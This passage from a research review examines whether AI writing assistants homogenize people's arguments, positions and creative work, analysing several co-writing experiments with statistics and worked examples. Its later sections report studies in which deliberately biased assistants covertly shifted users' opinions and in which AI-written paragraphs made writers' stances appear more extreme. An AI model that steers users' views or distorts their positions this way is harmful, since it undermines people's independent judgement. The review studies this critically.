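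How far competition between assistants protects variety depends mainly on how similar the texts written with different assistants are. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all significantly shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of 20 scales, and that no two significantly shifted them in opposite directions. Those scales measure how readers perceive texts and their writers, so different assistants could still suggest different arguments.

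## Co-writing experiments that compare arguments

In a co-writing experiment, people write essays while an assistant offers continuations or comments, and researchers compare the results with essays that similar people wrote alone. In two such experiments, about three years apart, researchers extracted the points writers made and measured how much those points differed. In both, the points varied slightly less among writers who had one feedback-tuned assistant, but the results suggest different explanations.

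### The first controlled test

Padmakumar and He ran the first controlled test between March and July 2023, using two OpenAI models that are now obsolete, the base model GPT-3 and the feedback-tuned InstructGPT. Their 38 writers produced 300 essays on ten topics from a New York Times series for students. For each topic, they wrote ten essays alone, ten with GPT-3 and ten with InstructGPT. Six topics were yes-or-no questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes, and four were more open, such as what students should learn in school.

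Writers had to ask the model for suggestions at least five times per essay. They asked about nine times and accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time, and the models wrote about a third of the characters. The instructions encouraged writers to use the model as much as possible, so people might rely on an assistant less in ordinary life.

The first four rows of the table are homogenization scores, so higher values mean the essays were more alike. The last row is the share of key points that count as different at a clustering threshold of 0.7, so lower values mean less variety.

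| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points, Rouge-L | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points, BertScore | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Full essays, Rouge-L | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Full essays, BertScore | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |
| Share of different key points | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.738 |

The essays written with InstructGPT were the least varied on every measure. With BertScore, similarity rose about twice as much for full essays as for key points, which could mean that much of the convergence was in wording. This is weak evidence, because similarity rose equally for both with Rouge-L, and scores for short lists of key points and full essays may not be comparable.

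The narrowing may also depend on the kind of question. With Rouge-L on key points, the essays written with InstructGPT differed from the unassisted ones at the 5% level on three of the four open questions but on only two of the six yes-or-no questions. With BertScore, they differed on two of the open questions and two of the yes-or-no questions. These counts are small and the tests are too lenient, but they are a reason not to assume the average result holds for disputes with two clear sides.

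Padmakumar and He also rated one essay per topic from each setting for relevance, grammar and depth of discussion, and found no clear differences. These early models seem to have made the essays slightly less varied without making them better, although ten essays per setting are too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Base and feedback-tuned assistants

GPT-3 supplied slightly more of the text than InstructGPT, 36% compared with 32%, yet the essays written with it did not differ significantly from unassisted essays overall. This is probably because GPT-3's suggestions were more varied. The five continuations a writer saw at once had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.11 with GPT-3 and 0.20 with InstructGPT. The researchers used the same sampling settings for both models, including a fairly high temperature of 0.9, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Different writers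 who asked for continuations of similar openings would probably see more similar sentences from InstructGPT than from GPT-3. When the models wrote whole essays on their own, InstructGPT's were again more alike.

The GPT-3 results are compatible with a small effect or none, so they do not show that base models have no effect. By Rouge-L, the similarity of key points rose by 0.0042 with GPT-3, about a third of the 0.0124 rise with InstructGPT. By BertScore, the similarity of key points fell slightly with GPT-3, while the similarity of full essays rose. The direct comparison of the two assisted groups is better evidence that the models differed, since the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the GPT-3 essays on all four versions of the score.

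It is harder to say that feedback tuning caused the difference, because the experiment used only one model of each kind, and any other difference in how OpenAI trained them could also have mattered. Testing several pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a feedback-tuned version of it, would give a clearer answer.

Most people now write with feedback-tuned assistants, so the comparison between InstructGPT and no assistant is more relevant to them. But the GPT-3 essays show that a model can write a third of a group's text without making the essays much more alike. The amount of text an assistant contributes is therefore a poor guide to how much it narrows the range of views a group expresses, unless one also knows how varied its suggestions are.

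### Tracing the loss to the model's text

Padmakumar and He used the keystroke records to check whether the text that had become more alike came from the writers or the model. They matched each key point to the essay sentence that shared the most words with it, again using Rouge-L. If the model had written more than half of that sentence's characters, they attributed the key point to the model, and otherwise to the writer. In the median essay, about 40% of the key points came from the model, but the share ranged from none to all.

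The researchers then calculated similarity separately for the two kinds of key point. Points credited to InstructGPT were more alike than those credited to GPT-3, but points credited to the writers were about equally alike in both groups. Writers also repeated common five-word phrases at much the same rate with or without a model, while InstructGPT's text repeated them more often. Padmakumar and He conclude that the loss of diversity came mainly from text that InstructGPT inserted, and that the assistant did not affect the arguments writers came up with themselves.

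The evidence for the second part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the comparison of writers' own key points includes only the two assisted groups. If both models drew writers towards the same few ideas, the writers' own points would narrow equally in both groups and the comparison would show no difference.

Comparing the writers' own key points with unassisted essays would avoid this problem, but it would make the assisted writers look more varied than they are. Padmakumar and He explain in a footnote that the writer's points are only some of the points in a co-written essay, so comparing them with complete unassisted essays would be unfair. With about seven points per essay and 40% from the model, a typical writer would contribute about four, and two lists of four have fewer chances to overlap than two lists of seven.

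Researchers could remove points at random from the unassisted essays until the lists were equally long, but the comparison might still be misleading. If a model tends to supply the most obvious arguments, the ones left for the writer will be more unusual than a random selection. The writers' own points would then look varied even if the assistant had narrowed the range of ideas they considered.

The comparison of phrases does include unassisted essays, but neither it nor the rule for crediting key points can detect a borrowed idea in new words. The rule may also deny writers credit for their own ideas when they let the model finish the sentence. The keystroke records are therefore good evidence that inserted text made the essays more alike, but they don't show whether the assistant also influenced what people wrote themselves. Padmakumar and He add that their experiment covers single interactions,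 and that repeated use might change how people write.

### Assistants that comment on a draft

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar and colleagues used much newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to comment on drafts as participants wrote them. The comments were no more than 50 words long, and the assistants had instructions to offer suggestions instead of solutions. Participants could also ask them questions in a chat window. Each participant wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, on prompts from the same newspaper series that Padmakumar and He used. The analysis covers 247 of the 419 recruits.

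Some participants wrote alone, some had one general-purpose assistant, and some had two models at once in different roles. On argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments and worked on persuasiveness, while the other concentrated on reasoning, evidence and organization. The researchers randomly assigned the models to these roles.

The mean similarity of the points extracted from the essays was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two (p = .033 for one assistant versus none). On a quality scale from 1 to 5, essays scored 0.33 points higher with one assistant and 0.23 points higher with two. Quality and variety do seem to trade off with these models, since people with one assistant wrote better essays that were slightly more alike.

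This result also bears on the question the keystroke records left open. The assistants mostly commented on drafts, so they may have reduced variety by influencing which ideas people chose to develop. In one example, a participant asked ChatGPT for help organizing the benefits of following the news and received a list of arguments sorted into categories. People who did this could end up with similar arguments even if they typed every word themselves. But Kumar and colleagues did not analyze the conversations in depth, so it is unclear how often people received ready-made arguments, or whether anyone copied sentences from the chat.

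People who wrote with two assistants produced ideas almost exactly as varied as those of people who wrote alone. A second assistant might therefore prevent the narrowing, but the experiment does not establish that two assistants preserve more variety than one, because the comparison between them has a p-value of .065, above the usual threshold of .05.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear because the number of assistants and their roles changed together. A single assistant that always asked for counterarguments might lead writers to less obvious points, and two assistants with the same general role might narrow ideas as much as one. Researchers would need four assisted groups to separate these explanations, with one or two assistants in either general or specialized roles. Confusion could also explain the difference. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or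 confused, and if some of them stopped reading the comments, their essays would resemble unassisted ones.

The similarity scores also combine essays from three argumentative and three creative prompts. If all six prompts counted equally, the overall rise of 0.013 could reflect a rise of 0.026 for the creative essays and none for the argumentative ones, or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues do not report separate figures, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about arguments.

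### Writers from different cultures

A population can also lose variety when groups within it become more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 Indian and 58 American writers, each of whom had lived in one country all their life. The researchers randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever a writer paused. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions made up about 53% of the text in the assisted Indian essays and 42% in the American ones.

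The mean cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI assistance and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Assistance also made essays by people from the same country more alike, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The p-values are much too small because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs from 118 people as independent, but the effect sizes are still useful as descriptions.

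To see which group had moved, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from one country with unassisted essays from the other. Assistance brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted writing, and American essays 0.12 closer to the Indians'. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's country from an essay's embedding. Its accuracy was 90.6% for unassisted essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always predicting "India" would have been right for 55% of the assisted writers, so the assisted emails contained very little that identified their writers' country.

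The evidence that the suggestions changed what people said they liked is weaker. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 assisted Indian writers chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 unassisted ones. If the suggestions had no influence, all three sushi essays would still fall in the assisted group about 21% of the time. Among Indian writers, 54% chose an Indian public figure without assistance and 44% did with it, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

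The essays differ most clearly in their details. One unassisted essay about the Hindu festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and decorating the house with earthen lamps. An assisted essay also mentioned lamps, but much of the model's text was about family gatherings, joyous celebrations, happiness and warmth. Agarwal and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how common the pattern was.

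None of these tasks asked writers to take a side on a disputed question, so the study doesn't measure viewpoints. But three of them asked for a preference and either the reasons for it or the customs around it, and the Diwali essays suggest how an assistant might make a writer's explanation more generic without changing the writer's choice. Similarly, a pupil might still oppose a phone ban but replace an experience from her own school with an argument any pupil could make. Neither a measure of positions nor a count of general claims would detect that change.

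Measures of variety within each essay can also be misleading. With suggestions, the Indian writers used a wider range of words relative to essay length, even as their essays became more alike.

### Evidence from creative work

Many more experiments have studied creative tasks. In the meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies of people who worked with generative AI. They found that AI use made people's output slightly but significantly more alike, and that publication bias did not explain the result. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation.

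If each text is scored on how closely it resembles the rest of its group, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen assisted text will score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the studies in the meta-analysis covered divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The homogenizing effect was strongest for idea generation, where people had to solve a defined problem such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker for divergent thinking, where they might list creative uses for a paperclip. Finding reasons for or against a policy seems closer to idea generation, so the meta-analysis gives some reason to expect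 arguments to narrow.

The size of the effect may differ between argumentative essays and creative work. An essay writer with a firm opinion may ignore suggestions that don't support it, whereas people who list ideas for public transportation usually have no side to defend. In a familiar dispute, unassisted writers may already repeat the same few standard arguments, which leaves less variety for an assistant to remove. But someone who has to write about a question they have never considered may accept the first plausible argument they see, which could make the effect larger than in creative work.

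The meta-analysis also includes a few studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI. According to Dolan, their output remained more alike, although de Rooij and Biskjaer describe this evidence as preliminary. If the finding is correct, inserted text can't fully explain the similarity, because the model contributed no text to the later tasks. To test whether the same is true of arguments, researchers could have people write one essay with an assistant and then another on a related question without one, and compare the second essays with those of people who never had an assistant.

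### Where variety did not fall

Assistance made no clear difference to variety in either the GPT-3 essays or the essays by people with two assistants. Other studies suggest conditions under which a group might keep its variety, or even gain some.

AI assistance may be less likely to narrow the range of views when people come up with the ideas themselves. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors with different kinds of help. The metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied ideas, but not when it polished ideas people already had. This fits the distinction between drafting and revising, but a metaphor doesn't take a position, so the experiment could not test whether polishing distorts a writer's position.

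Another condition may be that different people receive different suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) builds on a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which the model generated all the plot ideas from the same prompt. In the new version, the model generated ideas while playing a range of characters. The ideas varied significantly between characters, though those from any one character were similar. The paper argues that people's stories become more alike because designers limit the AI to a narrow range of output, not because working with AI inherently has this effect.

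Varying the suggestions would be harder for essays, because an argument has to support what the writer wants to say. If an assistant showed different pupils different reasons for a phone ban, those who oppose the ban would have little use for any of them. The assistant would have to identify each writer's position first, or offer arguments on both sides.

Light use may also do little harm. Abdulhai and colleagues report that essays by people who used a model lightly covered much the same area on a two-dimensional plot as essays by people without access. This evidence is limited because it relies on how the plot looks and on 28 people who chose how much to use the model.

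*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, a larger study, seems to contradict the idea of narrowing, at least partly. It covers 6,875 essays in five conditions and uses AI-augmented essays rather than live co-writing. The paper focuses mostly on homogenization, but it found that "perspective plurality" varied more with AI. When the same model was given more specific prompts, variety in the depth of argument also increased instead of decreasing.

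These results concern how much a score varies from essay to essay, which is different from the range of arguments in the group. Suppose half the essays in one group discuss one perspective on phone bans and half discuss five, while every essay in another group discusses three. The first group has the greater variance. But if its essays all draw on the same five perspectives, and each essay in the second group chooses its three from a list of twenty, the second group covers many more perspectives. The study gives stronger evidence that the effect depends on how people prompt a model than it does that AI widens the range of views.

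### How large the effects are

The differences in these experiments would look small to any individual reader. In the study by Padmakumar and He, the key points of the screen-time essay described earlier total 90 words. When people wrote with InstructGPT, Rouge-L similarity rose by the equivalent of about one word for two lists of that length, from about 14 shared words to about 15. The extra word could be an uninformative one such as "should".

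The share of distinct key points is easier to interpret. In each setting, the ten essays on each topic contained about 69 key points. At the threshold of 0.7, about 54 of these were distinct when people wrote alone, 53 when they wrote with GPT-3 and 51 when they wrote with InstructGPT. A reader would therefore need about eleven essays written with InstructGPT, instead of ten, to find 54 distinct points. At the other thresholds, the loss with InstructGPT ranges from 3% to 9%.

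The effect could be much larger if people relied more on the model. When the model supplies 40% of each essay's key points, both points come from the model in only 16% of pairs drawn from different essays. If those pairs account for all the narrowing, the average rise in similarity across all pairs is much smaller than the rise among those pairs. If writers took 80% of their points from the model, the share would be 64%, and the average rise would be four times as large, provided that the model's points remained just as alike.

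Ten essays per topic are also too few to show what happens in a large population. In an invented example, people might make any of 300 equally common points about phones in schools, and each essay contains seven of them at random. An assistant then supplies 40% of the points in every assisted essay, always from the same 30. On average, ten unassisted essays would contain about 63 different points and ten assisted ones about 55, a loss of 12%. With thousands of essays, both groups would contain all 300 points, so a simple count would show no loss. But the 30 favored points would appear 4.6 times as often in the assisted essays as in the unassisted ones, and each of the others 40% less often. The effective number of points would fall from 300 to about 196.

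## Co-writing experiments that compare positions

Two experiments from 2026 measured the positions people express when they write with an assistant, and the results seem to conflict. In one, people who relied heavily on the assistant were more likely to write essays that took no side. In the other, assistance made writers seem more extreme.

### Neutral essays about money

In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 45 people wrote alone about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 wrote with access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a chat window. All were native English speakers in the United States. The researchers warned those writing alone that anyone who used AI would lose their pay. Those with access to the model decided for themselves what to ask it. Afterwards, they estimated how much of their essay it had generated, in steps of 20%. The researchers checked these estimates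 against the chat records, then classed 28 people as light users and 27 as heavy users. Twelve participants refused to let the model generate any of their essay.

The share of essays that the LLM judge labeled neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 34% or from 50% to 84%. If the essays that take a side split evenly between for and against, the first rise would increase entropy slightly, from 1.52 to 1.58 bits, while the second would reduce it from 1.50 to 0.78 bits.

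The paper's text does not state the shares, but its significance test allows a rough estimate. The test has a t statistic of 2.44 (ignoring the sign) with 69 degrees of freedom. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of neutral essays in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, then

t = (p₂ − p₁) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s² is the pooled variance of the labels (1 for neutral, 0 for anything else). Setting p₂ to 1.689p₁ and solving gives about 42% neutral essays among people who wrote alone and 71% among heavy users. This assumes that the test compared the proportions of neutral essays. The published figures also don't fit together perfectly. The degrees of freedom imply 71 essays instead of 72, and no whole numbers of neutral essays in groups of this size give an increase of exactly 68.9%.

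Entropy also depends on how the other essays divide:

H = h(n) + (1 − n) h(q)

Here n is the neutral share, q is the share of the remaining essays that argue in favor, and h(x) is the entropy of a two-way split into x and 1 − x. The table uses the estimated neutral shares with three possible splits between for and against.

| Essays that take a side | Entropy, writing alone (42% neutral) | Entropy, heavy users (71% neutral) |
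|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 1.56 | 1.16 |
| Three to one | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| All on one side | 0.98 | 0.87 |

If those who took a side split between for and against in the same proportions in both groups, heavy users' positions had between 0.11 and 0.40 bits less entropy. With an even split, the effective number of positions would fall from 2.95 to 2.23, and the variance (scoring for as +1 and against as −1) would halve from 0.58 to 0.29. Heavy users' positions could have higher entropy only if the people who wrote alone were much more one-sided when they took a side. The estimates suggest that heavy users' positions were narrower, but the groups were small, and the 29-percentage-point difference in the share who took a side has a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 53 points.

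It is also unclear how much of the difference the assistant caused, because people chose how heavily to use it after the random assignment. If only about four of the 28 light users wrote neutral essays, the share among all 55 people with access would be 42%, the same as among those without it. The whole difference could then come from people with little to say relying more on the model. If light users instead wrote neutral essays as often as people without access, the share among all 55 would be 56%, or 14 points higher than without access. The standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so comparing the groups as originally assigned would still not have given a clear result.

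Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays did not convey their actual opinions. The experiment gives little direct evidence of this, because the questionnaires covered AI and writing habits but not participants' own answers to the essay question. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. But someone can agree with balanced prose that doesn't sound like their own writing.

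### More extreme paragraphs about politics

A much larger experiment on political opinions found the opposite. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, recruited 1,501 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. (Another version of the paper, with a different title, gives slightly different estimates.) Each writer received three of 100 political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each, they rated their agreement, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

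One of three assistants then wrote another paragraph from one of these. The writer edited the assistant's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs blind on 29 attributes, such as political stance and the writer's apparent income.

The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.3 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100, 7.4 points more confident and 0.7 points less open to changing their views. Each comparison was between two paragraphs by the same person on the same proposition, so the differences can't come from different kinds of people choosing to use the assistant. The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, but including them did not change the conclusions.

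Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers' impressions of the writers matched what the writers had reported about themselves less closely when the paragraphs were AI-assisted.

Writers also disliked the idea of AI making their political stance seem more extreme, as the assistant was doing. On average, they rated their acceptance of this at 35 out of 100. In a follow-up experiment with 669 new writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to have this effect, and had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. The warning did not make them edit significantly more often or prefer the AI version less. The researchers note that people might check more carefully when they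 have more at stake. At least in an online study, a writer's approval of a text is weak evidence that it states their position accurately.

### Whether the political positions narrowed

Röttger and colleagues also found that assistance made writers seem more alike. The spread of readers' ratings, measured by standard deviation for scales and entropy for categories, fell significantly for 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 (15%). Some of this drop may be because ratings near the end of the scale have less room to vary.

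Most of the 29 attributes concern writing quality, personality, emotions or demographics, so the count of 22 is weak evidence about positions. The paper's main text does not specify whether perceived stance was among them. It does report that writers seemed more extreme on average.

Let e be the distance of a paragraph's rated stance from 50, the middle of the scale. The researchers used this distance as their measure of extremity when they later tried to reduce the effect. Suppose that a share q of the paragraphs supports a proposition and the rest oppose it, and that e has the same mean m and variance v on both sides. The variance of the positions is then

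Var = 4q(1 − q)m² + v

The first part of the formula comes from the gap between the two sides, and the second from differences within each side. In an invented example, unassisted paragraphs have a mean distance of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. Assistance raises the mean by the reported 4.3 points. It also lowers the standard deviation to 12, which means writers on each side become more alike.

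| Support for the proposition | Variance, unassisted | Variance, assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 | 1,002 |
| 90% | 450 | 453 |
| 100% | 225 | 144 |

When opinion is evenly divided, positions spread out overall, even though each side becomes more uniform. In this example, the variance would rise even if every assisted paragraph were exactly 29.3 points from the middle. When everyone agrees, there is only one side, so positions narrow. The increase in extremity therefore suggests that assistance moved writers further apart on divisive propositions, provided that most of them did not switch sides. It may have narrowed their positions on propositions with broad agreement.

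Entropy could still have fallen on divisive propositions if moderate writers moved away from the middle of the scale and left few paragraphs there. To see which changes occurred, researchers would need the distribution of stance ratings for each proposition. A single standard deviation across all 100 propositions would mix disagreement among writers with differences between the propositions.

### Why one result is neutral and the other extreme

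Both results could be true of the same group, because one study counted neutral texts and the other averaged extremity. Suppose that 100 unassisted paragraphs all lie 20 points from the middle of the scale. With assistance, 30 of them move to the middle and the other 70 move out to 35 points. The neutral share rises from zero to 30%, and average extremity rises from 20 to 24.5 points. But this doesn't explain why so many more of the money essays became neutral, so other differences between the studies probably matter too.

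One important difference is whether the models were given the writers' opinions. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some form of the writer's opinion, which usually indicated which side to support. In the money experiment, people could ask for an essay without stating a view, and a model that isn't given a side will probably discuss both. In a conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues published, a participant asked how money leads to happiness. GPT-4o-mini first called the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended with further qualifications. This participant, a light user, went on to argue that money can make people happy. A heavy user who copied the answer into an essay could easily have ended up with a neutral essay.

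The kind of information writers give the model also seems to matter. Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed most extreme when the model had worked from their bullet points. This may be because a list of reasons for one side leaves out the doubts that a writer would express in a full paragraph. If so, a model that expands the list into prose would produce a more one-sided text than the writer intended.

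Asking the model to be faithful does not seem to solve the problem. In a second follow-up experiment, with 769 writers and only bullet points as input, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the researchers described this tendency to the model and told it not to distort the writer's stance, the effect was still 6.2 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The effect fell to 3.4 points when they generated ten versions of each paragraph and used trained models to choose one whose stance was close to the writer's, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Paragraphs that seemed less extreme also tended to seem less confident and less clear, and writers valued confidence and clarity.

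An older experiment gives some evidence that models follow the opinions they receive. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) configured GPT-3 to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. In early tests, the model switched to the writer's side if the writer argued strongly against its assigned position, so they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to prevent this.

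The questions also differed. Writers can easily answer "it depends" when asked whether money leads to happiness, and by the estimate above, about 42% of those without an assistant gave that answer or a similar one. One unassisted writer argued that money brings happiness when it meets basic needs but not when people use it to impress others. A proposal to make vaccination compulsory leaves less room for such an answer, although a writer can still be unsure about it. The writers in the political experiment were also fairly sure of their opinions, with a median confidence of 74 out of 100.

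Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and one of the three models in the political experiment was ChatGPT-4o, from the same family. The measures may have contributed more, if the LLM judge mistook the heavy users' qualified prose for neutrality.

The finding that assistance makes writers seem more extreme is the better supported of the two. It comes from many more people and questions, and each writer served as their own comparison. Writers' choice to use the assistant heavily could explain the neutral essays but not the extreme paragraphs. However, Röttger and colleagues did not test what happens when a writer gives the model no opinion. Researchers could test this by randomly giving the model either the question alone or the question with the writer's rating, then applying both measures to the same texts.

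### Assistants that favor one side

Ordinary assistants may push different writers in different directions. Some researchers have instead built assistants that push everyone the same way, then tested whether people's opinions change along with their writing. Bhat and colleagues note that experiments have found changes in both.

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock social media post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used a version of GPT-3 that either favored or opposed social media. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant requested a continuation and displayed it letter by letter, as though a partner were typing. Writers could accept it word by word with the tab key.

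A separate group of 500 people labeled individual sentences from the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Two people labeling the same sentence agreed 84% of the time. After writing, the participants answered a survey about social media. The researchers put the main question after other questions, because participants who had just written a post might feel pressure to give a matching answer.

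*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), a report on the study by Jakesch and colleagues, says that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely than people without assistance to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistants strongly biased and chose a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views, so the results show that such an assistant can change opinions, but not how often ordinary ones do.

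Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in a 2026 paper with two experiments and 2,582 participants. They also describe the experiments in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized tests in education, some without assistance and others with biased suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the study's other topics.

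Both the texts and the later survey answers moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the bias or its influence. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people before or after they wrote, and that "nothing helped". Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This suggests that taking part in the writing affects opinions, beyond the effect of the information in the suggestions.

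The shift in the survey was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and it appeared even when people did not accept the suggested text. If that is right, an assistant can change what people think without adding any words to the final essay. But people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who rejected them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

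These surveys measure beliefs more directly than texts do, but participants answered them soon after writing, so the answers don't show whether the new opinions lasted. Röttger and colleagues instead recorded writers' opinions before showing them the AI paragraph, so their study can show that a text departed from the writer's opinion, but not whether that opinion later moved towards the text.

### When a shift in position narrows a group

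If many people used the same biased assistant, it could shift the population's average opinion without making people's opinions more alike. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that attitudes converged towards the AI's position, they mean that people moved closer to the assistant, though not necessarily to one another.

Suppose a group of writers rate their support for a school phone ban from 1 to 5. At first, 30% choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4. The second, third and fourth rows of the table each describe an assistant that favors the ban and raises average support by half a point, about the size of the shift in the survey.

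| What happens to the group | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Everyone moves up half a point | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 5 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| A random quarter move to 5 and the rest stay put | 3.5 | 1.20 |
| A random half move up half a point and the rest move down half a point | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| A random quarter move to 3 and the rest stay put | 3.0 | 0.45 |

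The same average shift in position can leave the variance unchanged, nearly halve it or double it. The variance stays the same if everyone moves equally far, and falls if people move further the more they disagree with the assistant. It can rise if the assistant strongly persuades a few people and doesn't affect the rest, because those few then form a separate group.

For the case in which only some people move, let s be the share who adopt the assistant's position, D the distance from the group's original average to that position, and σ² the original variance. If the people who move are a random selection, the new variance is

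(1 − s)σ² + s(1 − s)D²

This variance is larger than σ² whenever (1 − s)D² is. Here (1 − s)D² is 0.75 × 2² = 3, far above the σ² of 0.60. An assistant that argues for a position far from the average can therefore make a group's views more varied until it has persuaded most of the group.

The published averages don't show which pattern occurred. Digital Watch reports that the influence was consistent across political leanings, which fits a roughly equal shift for everyone. But political leaning only roughly predicts someone's opinion on standardized tests, and equal average shifts on the left and the right could still hide large differences between individuals. The distribution of survey answers in each group would help settle the question.

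Similar reasoning applies to a two-way choice. Suppose an assistant doubles the share of writers who take its side, as in Waldron's account of the social media experiment. If the share rises from 30% to 60%, the group becomes more evenly divided and its entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.97 bits. If the share rises from 45% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.99 to 0.47 bits. Doubling the share narrows the group's views only if more than a third of the writers already took that side.

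Two assistants with opposite biases can also spread out a group's views (see the fifth row of the table). In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further (on a 0–100 scale) towards the paragraph's side than human-written ones did. The paragraphs covered many propositions and could argue either side, so this greater persuasiveness might also move readers apart if they saw different sides.

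An assistant that draws writers towards the group's average has a more predictable effect. D is then zero, so the percentage fall in variance equals the percentage of writers who move (last row of the table). If GPT-4o-mini did turn committed writers into neutral ones, and the people without it were about evenly divided, it probably reduced the variance of writers' positions without moving the average much. A study that measured only shifts towards one side would have missed this reduction.

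## Studies in which models write or revise the essays

The results of a co-writing experiment depend on both the model and the choices of the people who use it. To study the model separately, some researchers have models answer a question or revise essays that people have finished, then compare the results with the human texts.

When a model revises a finished essay, the original stays as it was, so each essay serves as its own comparison. Live writers can't provide this comparison, because no one can write the same essay for the first time twice, once with an assistant and once without. Researchers can also collect far more texts with models. Kim and colleagues generated 23,381 essays, while Padmakumar and He collected 300 from live writers.

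The disadvantage of these studies is that no writer can reject a suggestion, restore a lost sentence or ask for something different. The results therefore describe what would happen if people used the model's text unchanged. That is an assumption, though a plausible one, since writers in the political experiment by Röttger and colleagues left most AI paragraphs unedited.

### Essays written from the question alone

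Kim and colleagues used 195 debates from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature in which editors invited several people to answer the same question in short essays. The 1,039 human essays had a median length of 352 words. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) answered each question as many times as there were human contributors. The researchers then picked one representative main argument for each model and compared these five arguments with those of the human contributors.

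Within a debate, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. All five models often made the same argument. For example, when asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five answered that technology experts modernize government services but that the industry's influence threatens democratic accountability. The low rate alone doesn't show that all five agreed, because if three models make one argument and two make another, none is unique.

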